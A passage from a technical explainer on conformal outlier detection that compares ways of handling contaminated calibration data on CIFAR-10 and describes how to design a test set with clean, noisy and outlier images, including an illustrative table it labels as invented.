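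The tests used six image collections, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary inputs and the same rate of contamination in the training and calibration data. The table gives averages for a target false alarm rate of 1%. Detection is measured relative to doing nothing about the contamination.

| | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Detection, 1% contaminated | Detection, 5% contaminated |
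|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the outliers in | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores produced the most detections, but only because it let false alarms rise to as much as 3.6 times the target. Label-Trim came close to the ideal of removing every outlier. Using the 50 labels to build a small, clean calibration set instead detected nothing, because the smallest possible p-value was then about 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold.

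### The test set this calls for

A test of these methods needs separate results for clean ordinary inputs, noisy ordinary inputs and outliers. The tester can randomly split one collection into calibration inputs and clean test inputs, then make the noisy inputs from photographs or texts outside the calibration set. The next table gives invented results for two outlier scores, with thresholds set on clean animal inputs for a 5% false alarm rate.

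| Share flagged | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean animals | 5% | 5% |
| Grainy animals that the classifier gets right | 45% | 8% |
| Grainy animals that the classifier gets wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Wolves | 55% | 50% |
| Bridges | 97% | 85% |

Running the test on clean animal photographs checks the guarantee. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test photographs, about 95% of correctly implemented tests will flag between 3% and 7% of the test photographs as outliers. A result well outside this range suggests a programming error or a difference between the two sets of photographs. A result inside it does not show which score is better.

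The grainy animal photographs show whether the false alarm rate holds under noise, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The tester needs to report the rate separately for each noise severity and split it by whether the classifier was right, because an alarm is more useful when the classifier is wrong. Calibrating on photographs with the same random grain would restore the guarantee for the grainy animal photographs as a group. It would also raise the threshold, so the tester would have to measure outlier detection again.

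Score A catches more outliers than score B, but someone who has to check every alarm by hand may well prefer B. Suppose users send 900 clean animal images, 80 grainy ones that the classifier gets right, and 20 images of bridges. Score A raises about 100 alarms, 19 of them for bridges, and score B raises about 68, 17 of them for bridges.

For methods that control the FDR, the tester also has to build batches with a realistic share of outliers, because the guarantee and the minimum number of flags both apply to whole batches. For each batch size, the tester needs to report the average shares of clean and noisy inputs among those flagged, the share of outliers caught, and how often the procedure flagged nothing. Drawing a new calibration set for each repetition shows how much these figures depend on the set.
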